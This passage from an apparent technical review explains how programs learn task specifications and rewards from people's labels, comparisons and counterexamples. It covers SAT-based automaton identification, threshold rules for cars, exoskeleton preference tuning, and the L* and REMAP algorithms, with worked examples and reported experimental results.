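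A robot that asks questions while it works must also decide when to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) estimate how much each answer would improve the robot's next action, and the robot asks only if the improvement exceeds a threshold. It therefore doesn't ask about uncertainty that wouldn't change the action. In a driving simulation with 22 people, this method asked an average of 8.2 questions, compared with 10.3 for a method that asked whenever the robot was uncertain. Among people who cared most about speed, the car's average speed differed from the one they wanted by 7.9% with the first method and 14.7% with the second. Most of the second method's questions repeated the one it had just asked.

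### Aiming questions at what was taught badly

A program often has some information, such as a few demonstrations, before it asks its first question. People who demonstrate a task tend to attend to some aspects and neglect others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep the cup upright but give little thought to how close it passes to a laptop. If the program treats the demonstrations as equally reliable in every respect, it wastes its first questions correcting wrong inferences about the neglected aspects.

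Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, start from an earlier method that detects which features of a task a person taught badly. Their program discards what it learned from the demonstrations about those features and keeps the rest. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple on the table, have almost no effect on the reward. Most of the remaining uncertainty then concerns the badly taught features, so the ordinary information-gain rule selects questions about them. The program can also name the uncertain feature and ask the user to focus on it.

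Merker and colleagues first tested the method without the explanations, using a simulated person and a simulated robot arm in two scenes. They scored each learned reward function by the quality of the trajectories it ranked highest. The method beat standard information gain by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten, across 20 combinations of badly taught features. The largest advantage in any combination was 30.8%, after four comparisons.

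Twelve people then took part in a study using the coffee task. Each worked under four conditions: with neither the corrected starting point nor the explanations, with only one of them, and with both. In every condition they answered ten comparisons with the laptop as the badly taught feature and ten with the distance to a person. The corrected starting point and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and the two together improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects (p = 0.002). Used alone, they worked about equally well.

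People also found the comparisons easier with an explanation: their average workload on a 100-point scale was about 17, compared with 25 without one. But they did not clearly prefer having explanations. One participant said teaching the robot was easier when they knew what it was unsure about, while another liked balancing the features on their own.

Merker and colleagues made the task in their study simpler than it would be in practice. They told people its four goals, so the results measure how well the program recovered a known reward rather than people's own wishes. They also used demonstrations from a simulated person and gave the program a correct list of the badly taught features. In the simulations, the program had to work out this list itself, and it sometimes included a well-taught feature, which it then had to relearn from comparisons.

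The explanations also have a drawback that grows with the number of questions. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers contain no information about how to weigh it against keeping the cup upright. In simulations with one badly taught feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few comparisons and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the program learns, but they have not tested this.

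Telling a person which feature to focus on could cause a program that learns specifications by elimination to discard the true one. Suppose one trajectory keeps the cup upright and passes the laptop at an acceptable distance, while another stays farther from the laptop but spills the coffee. A person told to focus on the laptop will prefer the second trajectory, although it is unacceptable. Under the membership-respecting assumption, that answer rules out the true specification. Merker and colleagues avoid the problem because their model of the person's answer counts only the feature that the explanation names. An elimination program would need a similar adjustment before it could use such explanations.

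## First domain: robot tasks written as finite automata

Shah and colleagues first tested their program on the tiled floor. The robot already had the rule about lava and recharging, so the program had to learn only the drying rule.

The built-in rule makes the problem much smaller. An automaton for the whole task needs a fifth kind of event, lava, and five states: four to record whether the robot is wet and whether it has recharged, and one for failure. There are nearly 10¹⁹ automata of that size, compared with 4.25 million with three states and four kinds of event. The rule also lets the program answer some questions without the user, since any trajectory that enters lava is unacceptable.

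### Finding the smallest automaton

After each answer, the elimination loop needs automata that fit all answers so far. A computer could check 4.25 million automata one by one, but not 10¹⁹. Finding the smallest automaton that fits them is NP-hard, and *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) cites a proof that even getting close to the smallest size is hard.

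Shah and colleagues therefore turn the search into a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which means finding true or false values for a formula's variables that make the whole formula true. SAT is also hard in the worst case, but programmers have spent decades making SAT solvers fast on the formulas that come up in practice. A solver either finds values that work or determines that none exist.

The translation comes from Heule and Verwer, in *Using a satisfiability solver to identify deterministic finite state automata*. It starts with a prefix tree, in which each trajectory is a path from a common root and trajectories that begin the same way share nodes. Suppose the user has labelled four trajectories, and the program adds "water, dryer, recharge", which has no label yet. The tree has seven nodes:

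| Node | Events so far | Acceptable? | State in the drying automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | no label | dry |
| 1 | plain | yes | dry |
| 2 | plain, recharge | yes | dry |
| 3 | water | yes | wet |
| 4 | water, recharge | no | failed |
| 5 | water, dryer | no label | dry |
| 6 | water, dryer, recharge | no label | dry |

The tree fits the labels but does not cover new trajectories. To get an automaton that does, the program merges nodes into states. Heule and Verwer treat this as a colouring problem, in which each colour represents a state and nodes of the same colour merge.

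An acceptable node and an unacceptable one can't have the same colour. If two nodes have the same colour, any nodes they lead to by the same event must also share a colour, because an automaton's next state depends only on its current state and the event.

The four labels in this tree are the ones that ruled out two-state automata earlier. In colouring terms, nodes 1, 3 and 4 all need different colours. The last column of the table shows that three colours are enough.

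Heule and Verwer's program first looks for a large group of nodes that all conflict with one another, such as nodes 1, 3 and 4. The size of this group is the smallest number of colours worth trying. If the solver finds no valid colouring, the program adds a colour and tries again. The first automaton it finds is the smallest possible, because the solver has ruled out every smaller size.

The formula has three kinds of variable:

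- x(v, i) is true if trajectory v ends in state i.
- y(e, i, j) is true if event e moves the automaton from state i to state j.
- z(i) is true if state i accepts.

Short conditions connect these variables. Every node must have a state, and each state must have only one next state for each event. If a node is in state i and event e leads to a node in state j, then y(e, i, j) is true. If v ends in state i, then z(i) is true when the user labelled v acceptable and false when the user labelled v unacceptable.

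With the y and z variables, the formula's length grows only in proportion to the number of nodes. If Heule and Verwer had used the x variables alone, the formula would have had to relate pairs of nodes, and its length would have grown with the square of the number of nodes. They tested the method on random problems whose smallest automata had 16 to 21 states, and it solved each one within about five minutes on a Pentium 4 desktop computer.

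A solver trying to show that no ten-state automaton fits may have to rule out the same automaton under each of the about 3.6 million ways to number its states. Ulyantsev and colleagues avoid this repetition by requiring the states to be numbered in the order in which a systematic search from the initial state reaches them, which leaves one numbering per automaton. The Python library *dfa-identify*, which Vazquez-Chanlatte helped to write, includes this method and an earlier one from Heule and Verwer that removes only some of the duplicate numberings. The library can also return every smallest automaton that fits, so a program can pick two and look for a trajectory that one accepts and the other rejects.

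### Adding comparisons to the formula

Heule and Verwer's formula handles only labels. Shah and colleagues add a condition for comparisons, which follows from the assumption that preferences are membership-respecting.

Suppose the user prefers trajectory v to trajectory w, so that v must be acceptable if w is. If w ends in state j and v ends in state i, then j can accept only if i also accepts. The program doesn't know in advance where either trajectory will end, so it adds the condition for every pair of states:

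(x(w, j) and x(v, i)) implies (z(j) implies z(i))

An answer of "equal" adds the same condition in both directions, and "cannot compare" adds nothing. The condition is always true when i and j are the same state, so a comparison adds k(k − 1) useful conditions for an automaton with k states, or 6 for three states and 1,560 for forty.

Let w be "water, recharge" and v be "water, dryer, recharge". Suppose the user hasn't labelled either one but prefers v. In the correct automaton, w ends in the failed state, which rejects, and v ends in the dry state, so the condition holds. A wrong automaton that forbids recharging after a visit to the dryer, instead of after water, accepts w and rejects v. This breaks the condition, so the solver can no longer return that automaton.

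This comparison removes one in nine of the three-state automata, or about 472,000 of the 4.25 million. The two trajectories end in different states in four ninths of the automata, and the comparison rules out the quarter of those that accept w and reject v. A label on either trajectory would remove half of all the automata. In the earlier example with four trajectories and 16 candidates, a comparison removed a quarter. The share is smaller here because both trajectories often end in the same state of a small automaton, which must then accept both or reject both.

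Both trajectories still need labels, because a comparison can replace a label only when both trajectories are acceptable or both are unacceptable. For example, if the user prefers "plain, recharge" to "water, dryer, recharge" and labels the second acceptable, the first must be acceptable too, so it needs no label.

### The simulated teacher

Shah and colleagues ran the experiment with a simulated teacher instead of a human. The teacher had the correct automaton and used it to answer every question. For comparisons, they also gave it a random preference order that respected membership and left about a tenth of pairs incomparable. In equivalence checks, the teacher chose counterexamples at random.

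The researchers fixed the penalty for asking for a comparison at 1 and set the penalty for asking for a label to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The bandit algorithm described earlier chose between the two kinds of question. In the baseline, comparisons had an infinite penalty, so the program used only labels and equivalence checks.

Unlike a random order, a person's preferences may have a pattern that a program could learn to predict, such as consistently favoring short routes. A person's preferences may also fail to be membership-respecting. The experiment can't show how the program would handle this, because the simulated teacher's preferences are always membership-respecting.

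### Results on the floor task

As the penalty for requesting a label rose, the program used fewer labels but more questions in total. Each time the penalty doubled, the program used an average of 2.03 extra comparisons for every label it avoided. The number of labels fell well below the baseline.

Shah and colleagues also ran Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's version of L∗ on the task. Like the original, it tells states apart by requesting labels for continuations of a sequence. The drying rule needs two tests, one on the sequence as it stands and one on the sequence followed by a recharge. The sequence leads to the failed state if the first is unacceptable, to the wet state if only the second is, and to the dry state if both are acceptable. For "water, dryer", the program requests labels for "water, dryer" and "water, dryer, recharge". Both are acceptable, so the dryer has returned the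 robot to the dry state.

L∗ must learn 12 transitions, one for each of the four kinds of event in each of the three states. It needed 11 labels and 2 equivalence checks, not counting repeated questions and those answered by the built-in rule about lava and recharging.

Shah and colleagues' program also needed 2 equivalence checks. At a cost ratio of 4, it used fewer than 11 labels but needed more questions overall than L∗. L∗ would therefore be better for a user who finds labeling as easy as comparing. However, L∗ can learn only automata and similar machines, while Shah and colleagues' method can also learn other kinds of specification. They suggest combining the two methods by using L∗ to propose the label questions.

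L∗ may do worse when the teacher makes mistakes. In L∗LM, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues had a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, label trajectories for the same floor task, and gave the learning program two demonstrations. They compared L∗ with a program that used a SAT solver to find small automata and asked only about trajectories on which two such automata disagreed. The SAT-based program did at least as well as L∗ in every condition. Its advantage was clearest when the model's instructions left out the drying rule or the model wasn't allowed to answer "unsure".

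Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues think this is because L∗ asks many questions that matter little, and a wrong answer to any of them can make the automaton larger than necessary. The comparison was not entirely even, because L∗ can't use the answer "unsure" and they counted it as "no". But L∗ also did worse when "unsure" wasn't an option. Shah and colleagues' program also chooses questions on which two candidates disagree, so it may share the SAT-based program's advantage.

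### Larger automata

The drying rule needs only three states, so Shah and colleagues ran two more tests with simulated teachers to see how the number of questions grows with the size of the automaton. They averaged the results over ten runs.

In one test, the program had to learn counting automata, which accept a sequence if its length is a multiple of k. There is only one kind of event, and each automaton needs k states.

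| States | Equivalence checks | Labels at cost ratio 1 | Comparisons at cost ratio 1 | Labels at cost ratio 8 | Comparisons at cost ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.4 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 10.9 |
| 20 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 17.8 |
| 40 | 22.6 | 18.7 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 31.4 |

The numbers stay low even for forty states, but counting is an unusually easy task. With only one kind of event, an automaton must move through its states in a line and then loop back to one of them. Five states give 5 places to loop back to and 32 ways to choose the accepting states, so only 160 different automata use all five.

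The other test used sequences of zeros and ones, and the rule was "no more than n zeros in a row". A robot might have a similar limit on how many steps in a row it can spend on a hot surface. The automaton needs n + 2 states, one for each count of consecutive zeros from 0 to n and one for failure. Shah and colleagues tried values of n from 1 to 4. Each cell in the table gives the number of labels, followed by the number of comparisons.

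| States | Cost ratio 1 | Cost ratio 2 | Cost ratio 4 | Cost ratio 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3 / 3.1 | 6.5 / 6.3 | 5.6 / 17.7 | 5.1 / 34.1 |
| 4 | 12.5 / 10.5 | 11.2 / 25.1 | 11.4 / 41.3 | 6.8 / 84.3 |
| 5 | 23.3 / 14.3 | 20.3 / 26.9 | 19.1 / 71.7 | 17.9 / 147.2 |
| 6 | 32.4 / 34.6 | 28.6 / 59.0 | 25.8 / 143.6 | 23.6 / 218.6 |

At a cost ratio of 8, the program needed 218.6 comparisons and 23.6 labels to learn "no more than four zeros in a row", a rule most people could state directly. Shah and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of possible automata, which rises much faster than the number of states. For two kinds of event, there are 5,832 automata with three states and about 139 billion with six.

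The way the program chooses questions may also contribute, because its loss formula favours comparisons at high cost ratios even when they remove no candidates.

The number of comparisons needed to save one label depends heavily on the kind of rule, and the figure of 2.03 doesn't hold for these tasks. With six states, raising the cost ratio from 1 to 8 saved 8.8 labels and added 184 comparisons, or about 21 comparisons per label saved. For the counting automaton with forty states, the same change added only about 3 comparisons per label saved, so a larger automaton doesn't necessarily need more comparisons per label. With four states, raising the ratio from 2 to 4 added 16 comparisons and saved no labels.

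### The role of equivalence checks

Much of the information in these experiments came from equivalence checks. For the counting automaton with five states, the program needed an average of 6.4 checks, but only 1.0 label and 2.9 comparisons at a cost ratio of 8. Each failed check gave the program a labelled trajectory that exposed a mistake in its proposal. Shah and colleagues' cost formula leaves these checks out, so the label counts understate how much the teacher contributed. They acknowledge that the checks in the counting test were highly informative, which left less information for the labels and comparisons to add.

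When the teacher is a person, a practical system would have to approximate these checks with labels. *Learning Tree Automata with Term Rewriting* (2026) notes that the approximation takes many labels when the teacher is a computer program or a language model. By Angluin's formula, with the tolerances from the earlier example, the two checks in the floor task could take up to 81 labels, and 23 checks for the forty-state counting automaton could take about 2,600.

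A check can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so the totals would often be lower. But a check that finds none has to run to the end. If the second check finds none, it takes 44 labels, four times as many as L∗ needed for the rest of the floor task.

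## Second domain: thresholds on time, distance and reward

Many rules people set for machines are limits on quantities, such as arriving within a certain number of minutes or staying a certain number of metres away. To learn such a rule, a program has to find numbers instead of the states of an automaton. Shah and colleagues tested their program on rules of this kind, using the example of a new car that asks its owner questions during set-up, which has to be brief. The car already has fixed safety rules, and the answers determine only how long the owner will tolerate waiting and how close to other cars the owner is comfortable being.

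Suppose the owner accepts a trip if the wait is at most τ minutes and the car never comes closer than d metres to another car. Each pair (τ, d) is a candidate specification. Raising τ or lowering d relaxes the rule, which then accepts every trip it accepted before and may accept more. Such candidates form a monotone family, meaning they have an order and moving up the order never removes a trajectory from the accepted set.

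### The parameter square

Suppose the owner's longest acceptable wait, τ, is between 0 and 20 minutes, and the smallest acceptable distance from others, d, is between 0 and 4 metres. Each candidate is then a point in a square with sides of length 1, at horizontal position τ/20 and vertical position (4 − d)/4. Moving right allows a longer wait, and moving up allows the car to pass closer to others. The strictest candidate is at the bottom left and the most lenient at the top right. An owner who will wait 12 minutes and wants at least 1 metre of space is at (0.6, 0.75).

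Each trip also has a position in the square, which is that of the strictest candidate that accepts it. A trip with a 10-minute wait that comes within 2 metres of another car is at (0.5, 0.5). The candidates above and to the right of that point accept the trip, and the rest reject it. If the owner labels the trip acceptable, only the top right quarter of the square remains; if unacceptable, the other three quarters remain.

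The program does better by testing one limit at a time. Consider two trips:

- Trip A has no wait and comes within 2 metres of another car. The top half of the square accepts it.
- Trip B has a 10-minute wait and never comes closer than 4 metres. The right half of the square accepts it.

| Question | Answer | Part of the square removed | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A acceptable? | yes | bottom half | 1/2 |
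| Is A acceptable? | no | top half | 1/2 |
| Which is better, A or B? | A | bottom right quarter | 3/4 |
| Which is better, A or B? | B | top left quarter | 3/4 |
| Which is better, A or B? | equal | both of those quarters | 1/2 |
| Which is better, A or B? | cannot compare | none | 1 |

With labels alone, the program can repeatedly halve the range of possible values for each limit. It finds the waiting limit to within 20 seconds after six labels, and the distance limit to within 7 centimetres after six more.

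No comparison is guaranteed to remove more than a quarter of the square, and many remove nothing. If one trip has both a shorter wait and more space than another, every candidate that accepts the worse trip also accepts the better one. The owner will presumably prefer the better trip, which rules out no candidates. A useful comparison makes the owner choose between a shorter wait and more space.

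As with the drying rule, comparisons may not separate two candidates when one is a stricter version of the other. For example, "8 minutes, 3 metres" is a stricter version of "15 minutes, 1 metre". If the program picks two candidates at random from the square, the chance that one is a stricter version of the other is one in two. With a third limit, such as a maximum for sudden braking, the chance falls to one in four.

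### One hundred simulated targets

The square contains infinitely many candidates, so Shah and colleagues divided them into levels, as they had with automata. Each level is an evenly spaced grid, with 4 candidates for two points per side and 100 for ten. The number of candidates per level grows far more slowly than it does for automata.

The results are averages over 100 random targets. As in the floor task, a simulated teacher answered the questions using a random preference order that never ranked an unacceptable trip above an acceptable one. When two trips were both acceptable or both unacceptable, the teacher strictly preferred one of them only about a third of the time. Most of its other answers about such pairs must therefore have been "equal", which can remove as many candidates as a label. A human owner who reported fewer ties would probably give the program less information per comparison.

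Shah and colleagues again fixed the price of a comparison at 1 and raised the price of a label. Each time the label price doubled, the program used an average of 2.4 extra comparisons for every label it saved, close to the 2.03 in the floor task. (The sentence in their paper that gives this figure has "membership queries" instead of comparisons, evidently by mistake.) For each target, the average number of equivalence checks was the same at every price and in a baseline without comparisons, so the program was not replacing labels with extra equivalence checks.

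The program's greedy choice of questions helps explain why allowing comparisons sometimes increased the number of labels when labels were cheap. Trips that make a good label question also tend to make a good comparison, so the program may ask for the comparison instead of the label. For example, labels on both trips A and B would narrow the square to one quarter. But if the program compares them first and the owner prefers B, three quarters of the square are left, and a label on A may then remove only a third of that.

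### Rewards with a cutoff

If time and distance have separate limits, an owner who will wait at most 12 minutes rejects a 13-minute wait no matter how much space the car keeps. Another owner might accept the longer wait in exchange for more space. A weighted sum can express this trade-off. The program scores each trip on several features, multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and accepts the trip if the total exceeds a cutoff δ.

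Shah and colleagues point out that these rules also form a monotone family. If no feature is ever negative, raising a weight can only raise a trip's score, and lowering the cutoff can only let more trips through. With n features, the rule has n + 1 parameters: the n weights and the cutoff. For weights w between −1 and 1 and a cutoff between −n and n, they convert each parameter to a number θ between 0 and 1:

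θ = (1 − w)/2 for each weight

θ = (δ/n + 1)/2 for the cutoff

Here a larger θ means a smaller weight or a higher cutoff, so increasing θ shrinks the accepted set, whereas it enlarged the set for the car's square. Weights may be negative, for example on a feature that counts sudden jolts, but a feature with negative values would break the order, because raising its weight would move some trips above the cutoff and others below it.

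This kind of specification is a reward function plus a cutoff, so a program can use reward-learning methods to find the weights.

### Fitting the weights to comparisons

Suppose the car scores trips on two features. Promptness is 1 minus the wait divided by 20 minutes, and clearance is the closest distance divided by 4 metres. The reward of a trip is

R = w₁ · promptness + w₂ · clearance

The program has trips A and B from before, and a new trip C:

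| Trip | Wait | Closest distance | Promptness | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2 m | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 10 min | 4 m | 0.5 | 1 |
| C | none | 3 m | 1 | 0.75 |

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of each answer depends only on the difference in reward:

R(B) − R(A) = −0.5 w₁ + 0.5 w₂

R(C) − R(B) = 0.5 w₁ − 0.25 w₂

Suppose the car repeats the questions over several weeks, and the owner prefers B to A 70% of the time and C to B 80% of the time. The model matches these figures when the differences are ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 and ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Solving the two equations gives w₁ = 7.24 and w₂ = 8.93. For this owner, one more metre of space is worth about six minutes of waiting.

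Programs usually have many pairs and only one answer to each, so they can't solve for the weights exactly and instead look for the weights that minimise the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the sum of −ln P over all the comparisons, where P is the probability that the model gave to the person's answer. If the model gives B a 70% chance of beating A, the comparison adds 0.36 to the loss when the owner chooses B and 1.20 when the owner chooses A. If some weights predict every answer correctly, doubling them always lowers the loss, so programs also have to limit the size of the weights.

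With the weights above, A scores 11.7, B scores 12.6 and C scores 13.9. All three trips are acceptable if the cutoff is below 11.7, and none is acceptable if it is above 13.9. More comparisons can't narrow down the cutoff, since they depend only on differences in score.

Labelling trips as acceptable or unacceptable can narrow down the cutoff. If the owner calls B acceptable and A unacceptable, the cutoff lies between 11.7 and 12.6. A trip with a 5-minute wait and 3 metres of space scores 12.1, so labelling it roughly halves the remaining range. The comparisons have reduced a search over three parameters to a search along a single line. This works only if the owner uses the same weights to decide what is acceptable as to decide what is better.

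A program can also fit a reward directly to labels. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, model the chance that a person calls a trajectory good as

P(good) = 1 / (1 + exp(−R))

where R is the trajectory's average reward per step. A trajectory with a reward of 0 has an even chance of being called good. Adding a constant to every reward would change the predicted labels, so the data determine the level as well as the weights. Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated locomotion.

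### Neural rewards

If designers can't list the features that matter, they can replace the weighted sum with a neural network that gives each step of a trajectory a number. The program adds up these numbers and adjusts the network to reduce the same cross-entropy loss.

The extra freedom means that more has to be determined from the data. If a three-step clip has a total reward of 3, the network could give each step 1, or give the last step 3 and the others 0. A comparison involving the whole clip can't distinguish the two, but a robot that learns from step-by-step rewards may behave differently under each. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalises large rewards and abrupt changes in reward between steps.

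Nayak and colleagues used data from 350 human comparisons of simulated off-road driving. With each answer, the person also picked reasons such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path", and the network learned to predict these too. A robot trained on the task's ordinary reward reached its goal without a collision in 67.5% of test runs. Adding the learned reward raised this to 77.5%. The tests covered only four scenes. The ordinary reward also already included a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for collisions, so the comparisons refined a task that someone had already specified.

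Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also start from an existing reward, but theirs can be very rough, and the network learns only a correction to add to it. In a test with human answers, a simulated robot arm had to open a window, and the rough reward measured only the distance between the arm's hand and the window. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons in total, in batches of 20 while the arm was learning. The arm learned faster and succeeded more often than with PEBBLE, an established method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

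This is weaker evidence about human judgement than it seems, because the screen showed each clip's total reward as a guide, and the volunteers may have relied on it. Cao and colleagues also tested their method on a real robot arm, but a program generated the answers in that test.

Neural rewards are typically learned from hundreds of comparisons. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each answered 50 comparisons per task on two simulated robot-arm tasks, for a total of 500 per task.

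Comparisons can also come from people's corrections, without anyone answering questions. When someone stops a robot and corrects it, a program can assume that the person prefers the corrected trajectory to the one the robot had planned. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang (2026) converted 876 corrections from 120 people into comparisons this way. Some versions of the method also used the moments before each correction, on the assumption that the robot's behaviour had been getting worse.

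### Tuning an exoskeleton

An exoskeleton is a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. Its settings include step length and the timing of each push. Wearers can feel which of two settings is more comfortable, but few could give the best values as numbers.

In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used comparisons to find the step length that each of three able-bodied people preferred. The program could choose from 15 lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each person completed 20 walks and compared each walk with the one before, which allowed at most 19 comparisons. They could also ask for longer or shorter steps.

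Tucker and colleagues modelled comfort with a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar step lengths feel similar, so each answer also gave information about nearby lengths. Afterwards, each person tried the step lengths the model rated best, average and worst, without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them as the model predicted. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because the three lengths came from different parts of the model's comfort scale. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (2020) extended the approach to six gait parameters and six people.

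A linear reward can work with even fewer comparisons. *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri, 2025) described the assistance from a hip exoskeleton by six features, such as the strength and timing of its peak force. Eight people each answered 12 comparisons, walking for 20 seconds with each setting. The program fitted six weights under the Bradley–Terry model and selected a preferred setting for each person.

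Ramella and colleagues then had people compare their preferred setting with altered versions. Most people consistently chose the preferred one, but four of the eight did not when the alteration was to how quickly the force built up. Ramella and colleagues suggest that people are less sensitive to this feature. Twelve comparisons may also have been too few to learn its weight. The linear model may have contributed as well, since a linear reward can't place the best value of a feature in the middle of its range. A Gaussian process doesn't have this restriction.

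Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters of a hip exoskeleton for five people. Each tuning session had 20 comparisons and took about 21 minutes, including a short final test. If a person had no preference, the program recorded one vote for each setting. This brings the estimates for the two settings closer together but rules nothing out, whereas the answer "equal" in Shah and colleagues' program does rule out some possibilities.

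In the final tests, people chose their tuned setting over a random one 90.7% of the time. A random setting is easy to beat, although Liu and colleagues kept the random ones within a realistic range. When people chose the random setting, it was usually close to the tuned one.

Wearers can also adjust the settings themselves instead of answering a program's comparisons. In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, 11 people tuned four parameters of a hip exoskeleton this way and found a setting they liked in 10.9 minutes on average, after trying about 30 settings. The devices and the number of parameters differed, so the times don't show which method is faster. But when there are only a few parameters and the wearer can feel the effect of each, a program that asks for comparisons may be unnecessary.

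All of these studies looked for a single best setting, so they didn't need the cutoff that a specification of every tolerable gait requires. *ROIAL* (Li, Tucker and colleagues, 2020) came closer to such a specification by asking three exoskeleton users to rate each gait after walking in ordered categories such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". Users could also compare each gait with the previous one. The ratings located the boundary of the gaits to avoid, and the comparisons ranked gaits within each category.

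The model gives each gait a comfort score and places it in the lowest category if the score is below a threshold. Li and colleagues fixed the threshold in advance and let the ratings shift the scores, which has much the same effect as learning a cutoff. The program avoided gaits likely to fall below the threshold. In simulations, this restriction did not make it noticeably worse at predicting preferences among the tolerable gaits.

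Li and colleagues expected the ratings to be less reliable than the comparisons. To rate gaits consistently, a person has to remember all the earlier ones, while a comparison involves only the last two.

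## Learning automata from comparisons and counterexamples

Shah and colleagues' program searches for automata that fit the user's answers, while L∗ builds one directly from a table of labels. REMAP, a program by Hsiung and colleagues, keeps the table but uses comparisons instead of labels.

### The table in L∗

*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) presents L∗, an algorithm that fills in a table with a row for each opening sequence and a column for each continuation. An entry is 1 if the opening followed by the continuation is acceptable, and 0 otherwise. L∗ treats openings with identical rows as leading to the same state.

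Hsiung and colleagues illustrate both programs with a small rule over two kinds of event. On the tiled floor, these could be crossing a plain tile (p) and recharging (r). The rule is then to cross any number of plain tiles, recharge once, and stop. The sequences r, pr and ppr are acceptable, while the empty sequence, p, rp and rr are not.

L∗ starts with one column, for the empty continuation, and labels three openings: the empty sequence (0), p (0) and r (1). The empty sequence is the first state. The row for p matches it, so crossing a plain tile leaves the automaton in that state. The row for r does not match, so L∗ adds r as a second state and labels rp and rr. Both are 0, so they match the first state. The table is now closed, meaning every one-event extension of a state matches some state.

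L∗ proposes the two-state automaton that this table describes. A recharge moves it from the first state to the second, and any further event moves it back. The teacher returns the counterexample rpr, which the automaton accepts even though it contains two recharges.

L∗ adds rpr and its prefixes as rows. The empty sequence and rp both have the entry 0, but adding a recharge makes the first acceptable and the second unacceptable, so they must lead to different states. The table is therefore inconsistent, and L∗ adds r as a second column to separate them.

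| Openings | Nothing more | Followed by r | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty, p | 0 | 1 | not yet recharged |
| r | 1 | 0 | recharged once |
| rp, rr, rpp, rpr, rprp, rprr | 0 | 0 | failed |

The table has three different rows, so L∗ proposes an automaton with three states, which the teacher accepts. The table's 18 entries cover only 14 different sequences, so only 14 labels are needed.

### Unknown values in REMAP

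REMAP learns a Moore machine, a finite automaton with an output for each state. The outputs can be 0 and 1, or a longer scale such as safe, risky, dangerous and fatal. REMAP is given the possible outputs and their order in advance. It assumes that the teacher will prefer the sequence with the higher output, or answer "equal" if the outputs are the same.

A comparison doesn't supply an entry for the table, so REMAP fills each cell with an unknown and records the comparisons as constraints on the unknowns. In the example, it begins with three:

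| Opening | Unknown | After comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| empty | u | u |
| p | v | u |
| r | w | w |

The teacher judges p equal to the empty sequence, so v = u, and REMAP replaces v with u. The teacher prefers r to the empty sequence, so w > u. REMAP can now test whether the table is closed and consistent, because both tests depend only on which entries are equal, not on their values.

The row for r differs from the others, so REMAP adds r as a second state, as L∗ did. Comparisons show that rp and rr are equal to the empty sequence, which closes the table. REMAP then has a machine with two states and the outputs u and w. A constraint solver looks for values that satisfy w > u. The only possible outputs are 0 and 1, so u must be 0 and w must be 1.

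This is the same wrong proposal that L∗ made, and the teacher returns the same counterexample, rpr, with its value, 0. REMAP adds the counterexample and its prefixes to the table and compares the new sequences. The table is inconsistent for the same reason as before, so REMAP adds the column for r. The final table is the same as the one for L∗, with u in place of 0 and w in place of 1. The solver fills in the values, and the teacher accepts the three-state machine.

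Merging equal entries keeps the solver's task small because the table, however large it grows, never contains more distinct unknowns than there are possible outputs. Sorting lets REMAP avoid comparing all 91 pairs of the 14 sequences in the example. It sorts new sequences with quicksort and merges them into the list it has already sorted.

### What REMAP guarantees

If the teacher's answers are consistent and the equivalence checks are exact, REMAP always finishes with a correct machine that has the fewest possible states. Openings with different rows can't lead to the same state, so any machine that fits the answers needs at least as many states as the table has distinct rows.

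Suppose the smallest correct machine has n states. Hsiung and colleagues prove that REMAP needs at most

n + |outputs| − 1

equivalence checks, where |outputs| is the number of possible outputs. Each failed check either leads to at least one new state or establishes the true value of another group of equal entries. Both can happen only a limited number of times. For the recharging rule, the bound is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4 checks, and the example needed two.

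The number of comparisons depends on the size of the table. If the longest counterexample has m events and there are |events| kinds of event, the table contains at most

(n + m(n + |outputs| − 1)) · (1 + |events|) · n

different sequences. For fixed numbers of outputs and kinds of event, this grows in proportion to mn². Sorting N items takes on the order of N ln N comparisons, so REMAP needs on the order of mn² ln(mn²). The bound is loose for small problems. It allows 135 sequences for the recharging rule, but the table contained 14.

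### Office errands and crafting tasks

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on 14 tasks from two simulated worlds. The four OfficeWorld tasks include picking up coffee and mail and delivering them to a room. In the ten CraftWorld tasks, which resemble a two-dimensional Minecraft, an agent collects materials and makes objects in a certain order while avoiding hazards. A reward machine describes each task, and REMAP had to recover it from a simulated teacher. REMAP first learns a Moore machine, which gives its outputs in states, and then converts it to a reward machine, which gives them on transitions.

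With exact equivalence checks, REMAP found the correct machine every time. The number of comparisons was close to 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the final table. For 1,000 sequences, that is about 1,460 comparisons, while a version of L∗ would need 1,000 labels. For 10,000 sequences, it is about 19,500 comparisons.

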